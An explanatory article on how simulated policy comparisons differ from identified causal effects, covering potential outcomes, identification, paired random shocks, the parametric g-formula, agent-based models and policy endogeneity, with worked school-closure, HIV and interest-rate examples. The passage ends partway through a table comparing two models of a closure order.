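# Simulated policy comparisons and causal effects: what structural models can and cannot tell decision-makers about interventions

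## What is a scenario contrast, and how does it differ from an estimated causal effect?

A structural model, or simulator, is a set of equations or rules meant to represent the mechanisms that produce an outcome, such as how an infection passes from one person to another or how households respond to a change in interest rates. Analysts often run such a model forward in time to compare policies that nobody has tried, or whose past effects nobody can work out from the records. They run it once under each of two policies and report the difference. Epidemiologists, macroeconomists and climate scientists work this way.

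Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to close schools for eight weeks during an epidemic. Its analysts run an epidemic model with schools open and get 40,000 deaths by the end of the year, then run it again with schools closed and get 28,000 (both figures are invented). The ministry announces that closing schools will save 12,000 lives. The subtraction is correct, but it doesn't establish that closing schools would save that many lives.

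Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Write xₜ for the state of the system at date t, here the number of people who are susceptible, infected, recovered or dead. Write θ for the model's parameters, fixed numbers such as how readily the infection passes between two children in a classroom. Write g for the policy rule, an explicit statement of what the decision-maker does at each date. A rule may be a fixed schedule (close on 1 March, reopen on 26 April) or a response to the state (close whenever hospital admissions pass 500 a day). From a starting state, a value of θ and a rule g, the model produces a path of states over time, called a trajectory, and the analyst reads an outcome off it, such as total deaths. Call that simulated outcome Y(g; θ). The scenario contrast is the difference between two such outcomes, with everything else in the model treated alike:

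Δ(θ) = Y(g₁; θ) − Y(g₀; θ)

If g₁ closes the schools and g₀ leaves them open, Δ is 28,000 − 40,000 = −12,000, which means 12,000 fewer simulated deaths with the schools closed. Δ also depends on θ, which includes the rate of transmission in classrooms. If that rate were lower, the same two rules would give a smaller gap.

### Potential outcomes and identification

The ministry cares about the policy's effect in the actual country. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a textbook used mainly in epidemiology, defines such effects through potential outcomes, which are the outcomes that would occur under each of the treatments being compared. In its example, Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies five days later, but he would have lived without it, so the transplant had an effect on him. Hera has a transplant on the same day and survives, as she would have done without it, so it had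 no effect on her. In practice, nobody ever sees both outcomes for one patient. Hernán and Robins therefore turn to averages over a population, where treated people can stand in for untreated ones if the two groups are alike.

In an epidemic, whether one child falls ill depends on what happens at every other child's school. Hernán and Robins call this interference and describe it as common with contagious diseases. The effect of closing one child's school is therefore defined only once we specify what the other schools are doing. One solution is to treat the whole country as the unit. Let Y(g), written without θ, be the number of people who would really die if the country followed rule g. The causal effect of closing schools is then Y(g₁) − Y(g₀). Because the country follows only one rule, we can observe at most one of these death tolls, and there are no other copies of the country to average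 over.

A simulator can both give a simulated patient an operation and withhold it, but both outcomes come from rules that the modeller wrote, so they are informative about a real patient only as far as those rules are right about him. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, point out that each simulated run serves as a counterfactual for the others, provided the starting population stays the same. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* (2012) goes further and suggests that, because the control and experimental runs act on the same simulated people, the method may bypass what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we cannot observe one unit under two treatments. This is right inside the simulation, but the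 missing outcome is still produced by the model and not observed.

Econometricians use the concept of identification to describe when data can determine a quantity such as a causal effect. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of the kind of data available, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Lewbel gives the example of a coin flip that decides who gets a treatment. The average effect then equals the mean outcome among the treated minus the mean outcome among the untreated. Enough data would reveal both means, so only one value of the effect is possible.

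Failure of identification is a different problem from a shortage of data. In Hernán and Robins's heart transplant example, 7 of 13 treated patients died, which gives an estimated risk of 0.54 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.81. A larger study would narrow the interval. But if surgeons had picked the sickest patients for transplants, no study of any size could estimate the risk if everyone received a transplant, unless it also had information on how sick the patients were.

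The firing squad in Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, a paper first presented in 1995, makes the point sharper. A captain either signals to shoot or does not (C). A rifleman named Bob fires if and only if the captain signals (B). The prisoner dies (T) if Bob fires or if the captain signals, since other riflemen obey the signal too. Written as equations:

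B = C

T = B or C

Suppose Bob has fired and the prisoner is dead. To determine whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had not fired, Balke and Pearl first infer from Bob's shot that the captain signalled. They then replace the equation B = C (Bob fires exactly when the captain signals) with B = 0 (Bob does not fire) and recompute the outcome. The captain still signalled, so the others shoot and the prisoner dies anyway.

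If only Bob had live ammunition in their story, the second equation would become T = B, and the same steps would give the opposite answer, that the prisoner lives without Bob's shot. Yet both versions produce the same records. Either there is a signal, a shot and a death, or there is none of the three, so even a million executions would not distinguish the versions. The effect of Bob's shot is therefore not identified from such a record, though each version gives a definite counterfactual. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) make the general point in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that anyone with a fully specified structural causal model can immediately compute any counterfactual from it, but analysts in the social sciences seldom know the functions that a full specification requires.

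### Three claims in one number

Someone who repeats the ministry's 12,000 may be making any of three claims.

The most modest interpretation of a scenario contrast is as a fact about the model. With these equations and parameter values θ, the run under policy g₁ ends with 12,000 fewer deaths than the run under policy g₀. Another analyst can check this by rerunning the code, without any knowledge of epidemics, and if it is false, somebody has made a programming error. The claim could be true even if the model were completely wrong about how influenza spreads.

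Someone who reads the model structurally makes a stronger claim. They take the equations to describe a real process, in which children infect each other in classrooms and carry the infection home, and the contrast to be what that process would produce if the model is right and stays stable under the new policy. This stability is called invariance. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, trace the idea to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch and treat it as a cornerstone of causal analysis. A relation between inputs and an outcome is stable if it stays the same when the inputs change. If parents respond to school closures by gathering their children in one another's houses, the rate of contact outside school changes along with the policy. The structural reading then fails, even if the model matched the data well while schools were open.

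Some scenario contrasts have no structural interpretation. Balke and Pearl criticise a method they found widespread in economic policy work, which predicts the result of setting a tax rate, for example, from the average outcome in past periods with that rate. An analyst can fit an equation this way, put in a high rate and a low rate, and subtract. But past governments changed taxes in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so the equation mixes the effect of taxes with the effects of whatever prompted the change, and the difference between its two predictions does not correspond to any mechanism.

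The ministry's sentence is the strongest claim because it is causal. It means that closing the schools in this country this year would lower the death toll by about 12,000. That is a claim about Y(g₁) − Y(g₀), which does not involve θ. To support it, the analysts need evidence that their Δ(θ) is close to the real difference, and that evidence must be of a kind that would have come out differently if the effect were much larger or smaller. Such evidence is sometimes available. Hernan, Freedberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference*, compared simulations of individual people with a statistical method that predicts outcomes under each treatment from equations fitted to one population's data. On their account, a simulation can support valid causal inference if it meets three demanding conditions: its inputs come from the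 population in question, no unmeasured common cause distorts them, and its equations have the right form.

Someone who thinks the ministry's model is badly wrong can still agree that it implies 12,000 fewer deaths, and that this many deaths would be avoided if the world worked like the model. Saying the policy "will save" 12,000 lives leaves out that condition.

### Why a contrast is not a forecast

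It is tempting to call the ministry's figures forecasts, and in ordinary speech nobody would object. Runge, Shea and colleagues, in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, keep the terms apart. A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection is a prediction of what would happen if certain conditions held, and it usually comes with no probability for the conditions themselves. The 40,000 and the 28,000 are both projections. To turn them into a forecast, somebody has to judge how likely the ministry is to close the schools. At a chance of one in four, expected deaths are

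0.25 × 28,000 + 0.75 × 40,000 = 37,000,

a figure that neither run produced. Even this is too simple, since Runge and colleagues also require that the weighted scenarios cover, between them, the full uncertainty about the influential parameters. The climate projections behind the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are not forecasts in this sense, because the modellers projected the climate for several paths of carbon emissions without estimating how likely each path was.

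Whether someone needs the scenario weights depends on what they are deciding. Runge and colleagues observe that a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the public health agency that issues it and an uncertainty for a hospital. Similarly, a hospital planning its beds wants the 37,000 figure or, better, the full distribution behind it. The ministry needs the contrast, because it is deciding whether to close the schools and has no use for the probability that it will.

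A model can also get a forecast right and a contrast wrong, or the reverse. Suppose that the schools close and 28,000 people die, exactly as in the simulation. That match is evidence only about Y(g₁; θ), the model's prediction with schools closed. A rival model in which 28,000 people die whether or not schools close would have matched just as well.

### The dispute over the word "structural"

Many economists and computer scientists will find it odd to distinguish a "structural reading" from a "causal reading", because they consider a structural model to be a causal model.

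In computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, as Hünermund and Bareinboim describe it, a structural causal model consists of background variables, variables determined inside the model, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function is a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes by replacing it with a chosen value, as Balke and Pearl replaced Bob's obedience with B = 0. Changing the policy rule from g₀ to g₁ is also an intervention, but it substitutes a new rule instead of a single value, so on Pearl's view Δ(θ) is a causal quantity by construction.

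Heckman and Pinto reach a similar view, drawing on the econometrics of Frisch and his student Trygve Haavelmo. They define a causal effect as a comparison, made in a thought experiment, of the outcome at different values of an input with all other factors the same. The effect is well defined whatever the analyst can observe. They argue that Pearl's calculus cannot use some assumptions that economists rely on, such as monotonicity (a nudge towards a treatment never pushes anyone away from it), and that the potential outcomes approach handles unobserved variables awkwardly and does not ordinarily cover peer effects or market-wide adjustments. They also object that people trained in statistics tend to confuse what an effect is with how one estimates it. The economist Phil Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, calls causal inference a special case of structural estimation. Haile argues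 that even the average effect in a randomised trial has a precise definition only within a model of how the data arise, and calls the suggestion that such effects are "model free" nonsense.

The vocabulary has a practical purpose. Heckman and Pinto sort policy questions into four classes, and the last is forecasting the effects of interventions that no one has ever implemented. One of their examples is Daniel McFadden's work on the demand for a new transport system in the San Francisco Bay area, which had no rider data because it was not yet running. An approach that deals only with programmes already in place is of little use to a planner in that position.

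Other writers reserve the phrase "causal estimate" for effects that can be identified from data. Hernán and Robins work in this spirit. They are deliberately agnostic about what causation is, concentrate on numerical effects in populations, and want researchers to state which parts of a study's answer come from data and which from assumptions that nobody can verify. Arnold and colleagues, following an earlier commentary by Hernán, argue that regression guided by causal diagrams relies more on data, while simulation with interacting agents relies more on theory.

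The structural camp seems to have the better case on the definition, because Δ(θ) does compare outcomes with all else equal, and the equations of an epidemic model are plainly meant as causes and effects. But meeting the definition doesn't make the ministry's result an estimate. Heckman and Pinto themselves divide causal policy analysis into three tasks: creating a model that defines the counterfactuals, identifying its causal parameters from a hypothetical population, and estimating them from real data. They call the first "a purely mental activity". An analyst who writes down some equations, picks a plausible θ and subtracts one run from another has completed only that first task.

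Lewbel, like Haile, holds that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. If so, claims conditional on a model and claims determined by evidence may seem to differ only in degree.

Whether a quantity is identified depends partly on what the analyst assumes. In Haile's formal definition, a quantity is identified under a set of assumptions if the distribution of the observable data leaves it only one possible value among all the structures that the assumptions allow. Strong enough assumptions make this trivial. If the analyst allows only one fully specified epidemic model, θ included, then Δ has a single value before anyone has collected any data. Identification is therefore only as credible as its assumptions, and what matters is how many rival accounts they leave for the data to rule out. Assigning treatment by coin flip leaves a great many, because it requires assumptions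 about how people came to be treated, which the experimenter controls, and hardly any about how the treatment works. Every theory of the drug consistent with the data must then imply the same average effect. In the firing squad example, T = B and T = B or C are both consistent with all the data there could ever be, so the answer depends on which one the modeller chooses.

This suggests a rough test of a simulated contrast: replacing a disputed equation with a rival that fits the data equally well and seeing whether Δ changes. If Δ changes a lot, its original value depended more on the choice of equation than on the data.

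### The same line in recent work

The distinction also arises for simulators trained on data. *Physiological world models for human state transitions* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes models that would learn from wearable sensors and other records how a person's body responds to events such as a meal, a run or a bad night's sleep. Given a person's present state, such a model could generate one trajectory for an evening with a walk after dinner and another for an evening without. The paper describes these trajectories as "scenario-conditioned rather than counterfactual" when the training data are purely observational.

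People choose when to walk. If they mostly walk on days when they feel well, the model learns how blood sugar behaves on good days, and the simulated benefit of walking includes the benefit of having felt well to begin with. Before treating the simulated difference as a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues require evidence from assigned interventions, or other evidence that is informative about causes. They also require explicit assumptions about hidden common causes, effects that carry over from earlier treatments, adherence, and overlap between the groups compared. A large volume of recordings is not enough. Of their four levels of data collection, passive recording in daily life is the lowest, careful logs of meals and exercise come next, and assigned interventions, such as randomised crossover studies, first appear at the third.

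Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2026) use the term "simulator-conditional causal estimates" for much the same thing in *From Plausible to Causal*, which is about online communities simulated with language models. How relevant these estimates are to policy depends on how faithful the simulator is. The terminology is unsettled, since Goyal and Chandrasekharan keep the word "causal" while Zhang and colleagues don't call their results "counterfactual". Both papers, however, present their results as conditional on the model.

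## How are two simulated futures computed and compared?

Behind the ministry's 12,000 is a short loop that most policy simulators share. At each date t the policy rule picks an action aₜ, such as opening or closing the schools, and the model's equations turn the present state and that action into the next state:

aₜ = g(t, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, aₜ, εₜ; θ)

F stands for all the model's equations together. The new symbol, εₜ, stands for that date's shocks, which are chance events that the equations don't determine, such as whether one infected child sits next to another. A random number generator supplies them.

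To compare g₀ (schools open) with g₁ (schools closed), analysts take these steps:

1. Fix the starting state x₀, here the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people on 1 March.
2. Draw a value of θ from the range that they find plausible.
3. Draw the shocks for every date until the end of the year.
4. Run the model under g₀ and record the deaths, Y₀.
5. Return to x₀ and run the model under g₁ with the same θ and the same shocks. Record the deaths, Y₁.
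6. Subtract to get D = Y₁ − Y₀.
7. Return to step 2 and repeat, hundreds or thousands of times, then report the average of D and its spread.

Runge and colleagues liken designing such a comparison to designing an experiment. Analysts control some factors by making the same assumption about them in every run. They sample the remaining factors at random so that the comparison covers their whole range, and they run replicates.

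Both simulations start from the number of people infected on 1 March, which analysts have to infer from tests and hospital admissions because nobody counts it directly. Those data already reflect whatever measures were in force at the time, so poor records of that period can distort both simulated futures from the first day.

### Why both runs use the same shocks

Suppose the run with schools open happens to include a wedding at which 200 people catch the disease, and the run with schools closed does not. Some of the gap between the two death tolls then comes from the wedding. Reusing the shocks in step 5 puts the wedding into both runs, so they differ only by scenario. Runge and colleagues call this "pairing", a term from experimental design.

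The gain is easy to calculate. Let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of deaths across repeated runs under each rule, and let ρ be the correlation between the paired death tolls. Then

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If deaths have a standard deviation of 100 under each policy, independent shocks (ρ = 0) give the difference a variance of 20,000 and a standard deviation of about 141. Shared shocks with ρ = 0.9 reduce the variance to 20,000 − 18,000 = 2,000 and the standard deviation to about 45. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 5 deaths would take 800 pairs of independent runs but only 80 pairs with shared shocks.

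Pairing takes some care to program. If the program draws a random number for every contact in every classroom, closing the schools skips those draws, and every later event in the closed run gets a number meant for a different event. The usual remedy is to give each person and each type of event a separate stream of random numbers. If the shocks that worsen the epidemic under one rule make it milder under the other, ρ is negative and pairing makes the difference noisier than independent runs would.

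Pairing the runs does not change the average of D, but it does change the spread, and so it changes how often one policy does better than the other, a figure officials like to quote. Suppose closing schools prevents 60 deaths on average and the differences follow a bell curve. Closing schools results in fewer deaths in about 91% of comparisons with the paired runs above, and in about 66% with independent runs of the same model. The paired figure is the better answer to whether closing schools would help in a given epidemic. However, it depends on how the modeller chose to match the shocks, and no record could reveal ρ because the country follows only one rule.

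Pairing removes simulation noise, but not errors in the model. If the model's classroom transmission rate is three times too high, it is too high in both runs of every pair. Averaging a million pairs would give a very precise estimate without correcting that error.

### Schedules and rules that react

Shocks can change when a policy takes effect if the policy reacts to the state, but not if it follows a fixed schedule. In one draw of a toy epidemic, weekly hospital admissions start at 200 and grow by half each week while schools are open, reaching 300, 450 and 675. A ministry that closes schools once weekly admissions pass 500 would close them in week 4. In a second draw, with milder shocks, admissions grow by a fifth each week and run 200, 240, 288, 346, 415, 498, 597, so the same ministry would close schools in week 7. A ministry on a fixed schedule would close them on the same date in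 both draws.

Under the reactive rule, the number of weeks of school that children miss is also uncertain, so analysts who report only deaths leave out half of the comparison. The simulated closure date also depends on how well the model predicts admissions. If the model overestimates the epidemic's growth, schools in the simulation will close too soon.

A reactive rule must use only information the decision-maker could have on the day. A simulation can close schools one week before infections peak because the program can use future values. A real ministry learns the date of the peak only afterwards, and it sees reported admissions, which lag behind infections. If the simulated rule depends on the date of the peak, the comparison is between the present policy and one that nobody could carry out.

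The estimated effect depends on the baseline as much as on the proposal. The ministry's estimate of 12,000 deaths avoided came from comparing closed schools with schools that stay open whatever happens, but few governments would keep them open while hospitals overflowed. If the realistic alternative is to close schools once admissions pass 500 a day, that rule would also prevent some of the 12,000 deaths, and closing on 1 March would prevent only the remainder.

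### What "set the interest rate to 3%" leaves out

Macroeconomists face a harder version of this problem. "Set the interest rate to 3%" names a value for one variable, but the rate is usually a response to something, and its effect can depend on what moved it. A toy economy with two equations shows how:

r = m + d

y = 2d − r

Here r is the change in the interest rate in percentage points and y is the change in output in per cent. The central bank changes the rate either for no outside reason (m) or in response to a change in demand (d). Higher demand raises output and a higher rate lowers it. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = d − m. When the rate rises by one point, the change in output therefore depends on why the bank raised it. Output falls by 1% if the bank acted unprompted, but rises by 1% if it was responding to a boom, because the boom outweighs the higher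 rate.

LeRoy's *Implementation-Neutral Causation* (2015) calls causation implementation neutral when every outside intervention that produces a given change in the cause has the same effect on the outcome. "The effect" of the cause is unambiguous only under this condition, which fails here. Overwriting the first equation with a chosen value of r, as Balke and Pearl did with Bob's obedience, produces a single answer, −1%, by holding d fixed, which amounts to choosing the unprompted move. A later article, *Implementation Neutrality and Treatment Evaluation* (2017), extends the criticism to statistical methods for evaluating treatments. An analyst whose model leaves out how people come to be treated risks attributing causation where the condition fails. Writing down how treatment is assigned lets the analyst check whether the condition holds.

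Many forecasters work with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts variables such as interest rates, inflation and output from the recent past of all of them. When they use it to predict the economy with the interest rate at 3%, they get a conditional forecast. Like the tax predictions that Balke and Pearl criticise, it averages over the causes that have usually brought the rate to that level. In the toy economy, if m and d vary independently and by equal amounts, half of a typical one-point rise comes from each, and the forecast is that output will not change. That forecast is sensible for someone who only learns that the rate has risen, but it does not tell the central bank what would happen if it raised the rate.

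In *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez propose a method that falls between such correlations and a fully specified model of the economy. They use structural vector autoregressions, which add enough assumptions to sort the shocks by cause. An analyst can then give a scenario an economic interpretation by stating which shocks bring the rate to 3%. The paper also proposes a measure of how plausible a scenario is. This is useful because some interest rate paths would require a series of large surprises from the central bank, and people who kept being surprised would presumably change how they behave.

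The effect of a policy also depends on what people expect next. Suppose a lender prices a five-year loan at the average short-term rate it expects over the five years. If the rate is 3% now and the lender expects it to fall to 1% after a year and stay there, the loan costs (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.4%. If the lender expects 3% throughout, the loan costs 3%. The central bank has set its rate to 3% in both cases, but borrowing is much more expensive for a firm in the second. Central banks deliberately influence these expectations through forward guidance, which means announcements about future rates. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues study the power of forward guidance as one of their two applications. So in a model whose people look ahead, a policy rule is complete only if it covers the dates after the period of interest and the modeler states what those people believe about it.

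### The g-formula: a simulator fitted to one population

So far we have taken F as given. One way to obtain it is to fit it to records of individual people. In epidemiology, the best-known method for doing this is the parametric g-formula, which goes back to James Robins.

The simplest case has one treatment decision. Imagine 1,000 people with HIV. Their doctors look at the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that the virus destroys, and treat mostly those whose count is low. The figures, which are invented, show deaths out of patients in each group:

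| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Low CD4 count | 60 of 300 | 20 of 100 |
| Higher CD4 count | 5 of 100 | 25 of 500 |

Within each row, treated and untreated patients have the same risk of death, 20% in the first row and 5% in the second, so the drug does nothing. Overall, 65 of 400 treated patients die (about 16%), compared with 45 of 600 untreated patients (7.5%), because the treated were sicker. To predict the risk if everybody had the drug, the g-formula weights the treated patients' risk in each row by that row's share of the whole population: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. The same calculation for the untreated also gives 11%, so the difference is zero.

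An analyst can get the same answer by simulation. For each simulated patient, the program draws a low count with probability 0.4, assigns the drug regardless of the count, and draws death with probability 20% if the count is low and 5% otherwise. Out of 100,000 such patients, about 11,000 will die.

The method becomes worthwhile when treatment continues over time. This month's CD4 count influences whether a doctor treats the patient and how likely the patient is to die, but last month's treatment has already influenced the count. An analyst who ignores the count leaves the sick and the healthy mixed up. If the analyst adjusts for it in one ordinary regression, the adjustment removes whatever benefit the drug has by raising the count. Robins's answer is to follow time forward. For two months, with counts L₀ and L₁ and a rule g that sets the treatments a₀ and a₁, the risk of death is

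P(Yᵍ = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | L₀, a₀, L₁, a₁) × P(L₁ | L₀, a₀) × P(L₀)

where the sum runs over all possible values of L₀ and L₁. Each factor is something the records can supply: how often patients with a given history die, how the count moves after a given treatment, and how the counts were distributed at the start. With many variables and months, most combinations never occur in the data, so analysts replace the raw frequencies with regression models, and this is what "parametric" means. They fit a model for each variable given the past, then simulate the population forward with the rule in charge of treatment. That is the loop at the start of this account, with regressions for F.

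The formula works for reactive rules as well as fixed ones. *Comparative effectiveness of dynamic treatment regimes* applies it to rules for when to start HIV drugs, and notes that it is more statistically efficient than reweighting the observed patients but often requires more modelling assumptions. Other researchers have used it for exposures that they could hardly assign. *The effects of hypothetical behavioral interventions on the 13-year incidence of overweight/obesity* compares the risk if all children had kept to limits such as a maximum daily screen time with the risk under the "natural course", in which they behave as they otherwise would. *The effect of livestock density on Trypanosoma brucei gambiense*, a study of sleeping sickness in Africa, compares average livestock density with 1.5 times that density.

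### Three conditions, and a fourth about the regressions

The g-formula gives causal effects from records only if certain conditions hold. *Causal evidence in health decision making* (Kühne, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) states them for a single decision. Here A is the treatment a patient gets, L is the patient's recorded characteristics, and Yᵃ is the outcome under treatment a.

Exchangeability requires Yᵃ to be independent of A given L. In words, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the drug and those who did not would have fared alike under the same treatment. This fails if doctors give the drug more often to patients who look frail but do not record the frailty. The treated patients in each row of the table are then sicker than the untreated, so the comparison within rows is misleading, as the overall one was. Kühne and colleagues stress that data cannot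 test this condition. An analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how doctors decide.

A rule can also call for treatments that nobody received. The positivity condition excludes this by requiring P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every l that occurs in the population. If every patient with a CD4 count below 200 gets the drug, the records can't show how often such patients would die without it. A regression will still return an estimate by extrapolating from patients with higher counts, and the output won't flag the extrapolation. The same records might be enough to evaluate a rule such as "treat everyone below 200". Hernán and Robins devote a section of their chapter on treatments over time to data that identify the effects of some strategies but not others.

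Consistency means that if a patient received treatment a, the recorded outcome is the potential outcome Yᵃ. This requires the treatment to be clearly defined. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an operation that surgeons can perform in several ways. "The outcome under surgery" then has no single meaning, since one technique may save a patient whom another would kill. School closures have the same problem, because one region may close its school buildings entirely while another keeps classes for the children of nurses and police officers.

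The regressions also need the right form. *Revisiting the g-null paradox* (2021) examines a problem with meeting this requirement. When the three conditions hold and past treatment affects the measured confounders, which is the situation the g-formula exists for, some misspecification of the parametric models is guaranteed. This doesn't determine how large the resulting error is. In the experiment below, a treatment with no effect on survival did influence the CD4 count, and the g-formula still recovered the right death rates.

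### Agent-based models and borrowed inputs

An agent-based model also simulates individuals forward in time under a rule. Each simulated person, or agent, has characteristics and follows rules for behaving and responding to others, and the population's outcomes emerge from what all the agents do. The computation is nearly the same as in the g-formula, and the main difference is where the equations come from. The g-formula's regressions all come from the population whose outcomes the analyst wants to predict, while an agent-based model typically combines inputs from different sources, such as a clinical trial, a survey in another country and theory. Kühne and colleagues explain that such mixing is normal in decision modelling because a single database rarely covers everything that a decision depends on.

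Murray, Robins and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Inference Using Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula*, tested what errors the mixing can cause. Hernan and colleagues published a fuller version in 2017. The researchers simulated three cohorts of 100,000 people with HIV. All three followed the same causal rules and differed only in the prevalence of an unknown factor that influences both CD4 count and mortality. The simulated treatment did nothing, so its true effect was zero. The researchers estimated 12-month mortality in each cohort under three strategies: treating people as often as the data showed, treating everyone continuously, and treating nobody.

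The g-formula gave the right mortality in every cohort under every strategy. The agent-based model did so only when all its inputs came from the cohort being simulated. Its estimates were worst when every input for the high-risk and low-risk cohorts came from the base cohort. Some bias remained even when the only input taken from the base cohort was the direct effect of treatment. In that case, with treatment at its usual frequency, the model estimated mortality at 20.85% in the high-risk cohort and 5.60% in the low-risk one. In the 2017 version, taking any input from another cohort biased the mortality estimates and often the estimated treatment effect, so the model could show an effect for a drug that had none.

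Borrowing can fail even when the biology is the same everywhere. Suppose the unknown factor is a hidden illness, and that among people with low CD4 counts, 30% of those who have it die, against 10% of those who don't. (These figures are invented.) If half of the base cohort's low-count patients have the illness, the regression estimates a 20% death rate for low-count patients. In a cohort where 80% of them have it, the correct rate is 26%. The 20% estimate depends partly on how common the illness was in the base cohort.

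The false treatment effect is subtler. Suppose the drug raises the CD4 count without prolonging life. Among patients with a good count, some treated patients have it because of the drug, while untreated patients mostly have it because they don't have the hidden illness. So at the same count, treated patients die more often, and the mortality regression gives the drug a harmful coefficient. The simulated drug also raises the count, which predicts fewer deaths. In the original cohort, these two errors cancel and give the correct effect, zero. They no longer cancel if one of them comes from somewhere else, which is the risk when an analyst takes a treatment's effect from one study and puts it into a model built on another population.

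The experiment shows that borrowed inputs can produce a false effect, but not how large the error usually is, because its cohorts were very different. In *ABMs for causal inference*, the code that Murray archived for the 2017 article, the monthly rate that governs survival is 0.01 in the base cohort, 0.1 in the high-risk cohort and 0.001 in the low-risk one. Real populations will often be more alike than that. The two methods are also very similar in the code, since the "agent-based" runs call the same g-formula program and feed it coefficients from a file. Every version for a given cohort starts from the same random seed, so differences between the versions reflect their inputs.

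Arnold and colleagues object that this was hardly an agent-based model, because its simulated patients never interact. That makes it closer to a microsimulation, which moves separate individuals between states such as healthy, sick and dead. Interaction is the main reason for building agent-based models of epidemics, whereas the standard g-formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. The objection is right about the label, but borrowed inputs would still be a problem in a model with interaction, which needs those inputs and others too.

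Epidemiologists were already debating whether such models belong in causal inference. Brandon Marshall and Sandro Galea argued that they do, because they can generate counterfactuals for populations in which people affect one another and standard methods struggle. Miguel Hernán replied, in a commentary whose view of data and theory Arnold and colleagues follow, that epidemiologists have kept the role of theory small and have had to ask narrower questions as a result. Diez Roux wrote in *The Virtual Epidemiologist* that "systems modeling will never replace causal inference based on empirical observation". On this view, a simulation's conclusions are valid only as far as the model captures the dynamics that matter in the real world, though building one forces researchers to think about how those dynamics work.

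The two sides have since moved closer. *Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models* (Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, 2021) proposes that modellers design a simulation as if it were a randomised trial. They would state the causal quantity the trial would measure and the assumptions needed to estimate it, either within one population or from one population to another.

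Differences in how places treat patients are easier to handle than a hidden illness, because an analyst can write down and change a treatment strategy but not an unknown cause of death. An ordinary prediction algorithm can go wrong in a place that treats patients differently, because its risk estimates reflect the old pattern of treatment. In *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) instead use the g-formula to predict risk under a stated treatment strategy. They apply it to five-year mortality among people in HIV care in the US Veterans Health Administration.

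The ministry cannot use the g-formula for its school closure, because its unit of analysis is the whole country and it has only one epidemic to learn from. It has to borrow inputs from other countries, and some transfer better than others. The time from infection to first symptoms is probably much the same in another country. But the number of people a child meets on a day without school depends on household size, who looks after the children and how crowded the housing is, so a figure from abroad reflects those conditions where it was measured.

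## Why can data fail to show what past interventions did?

The ministry would have less need to borrow evidence if its own records showed what earlier closures had done. To learn this, it would want a full intervention history, a record of which measures officials applied, when, how strongly and in response to what. Real histories have gaps. Even a complete history can leave a measure's effect unidentified, because governments choose and time their measures in ways that let several explanations fit the data equally well.

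### Policies that respond to the outcome

Governments tend to close schools when hospital admissions are rising, and to extend unemployment benefits when people are losing their jobs. As with the tax rates discussed earlier, the data then mix the effect of the measure with what would have happened without it. Econometricians call this endogeneity. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (2024), a review of evidence from Italy, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, lists it among the main obstacles to measuring what pandemic restrictions did.

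The United States extends unemployment benefits in recessions. Pala (2026), in *Control VAR*, first estimates the effect of these extensions with a vector autoregression, the kind of forecasting equations described earlier, and they appear to cut unemployment sharply. But unemployment shows almost the same response in states that never extended benefits. Extensions begin when the economy is weakest, so the recovery that usually follows looks like their effect. When Pala uses the states without extensions as controls, the estimated effect is close to zero.

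Data can also suggest an effect that an intervention did not have. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a sovereign wealth fund, and the amount follows the fund's returns. Share prices boomed before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and the biggest dividends followed those booms, so an analysis of Alaska alone suggests that a bigger dividend lowers employment. Employment follows the same pattern in states that pay no dividend, and with those states as controls, Pala finds no fall in employment from a bigger dividend.

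Control groups can show a policy's effect only if the policy doesn't affect them and they share the trends that policymakers respond to. The first condition is hard to meet in an epidemic because infections cross borders.

Governments may even change a policy in response to a simulation. In *Analyzing Differences between Scenarios*, Hendry and Pretis describe how suggestions that half a million people might die under Britain's existing policy led to a new policy of social isolation, after which the predicted deaths fell dramatically. Because the old policy had been replaced, nobody could observe how many people would have died under it.

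### Two models of one closure

People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. They read about full hospitals, cancel dinners and keep their children at home, and officials don't record when these changes happen.

Suppose daily infections are at 1,000 on the day a closure order begins. Until then they had been growing at a rate of 0.20 a day, doubling every three and a half days. From that day on the rate is −0.05, so they halve about every two weeks. Two modellers try to explain the 0.25 drop in the growth rate.

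In model A, the order causes the whole fall. In model B, the order causes 0.10 of it and voluntary caution causes the other 0.15. The caution starts on the same day as the order but would have started without it.

If infections begin at 1,000 a day and grow at a constant rate r, the total over 14 days is

1,000 × (e¹⁴ʳ − 1) / r

With the order, r is −0.05 in both models and the total is about 10,068. Without the order, r stays at 0.20 in model A. In model B people are still cautious, so r is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.

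| | Growth rate without the order | Infections with the order | Infections without the order | Infections averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
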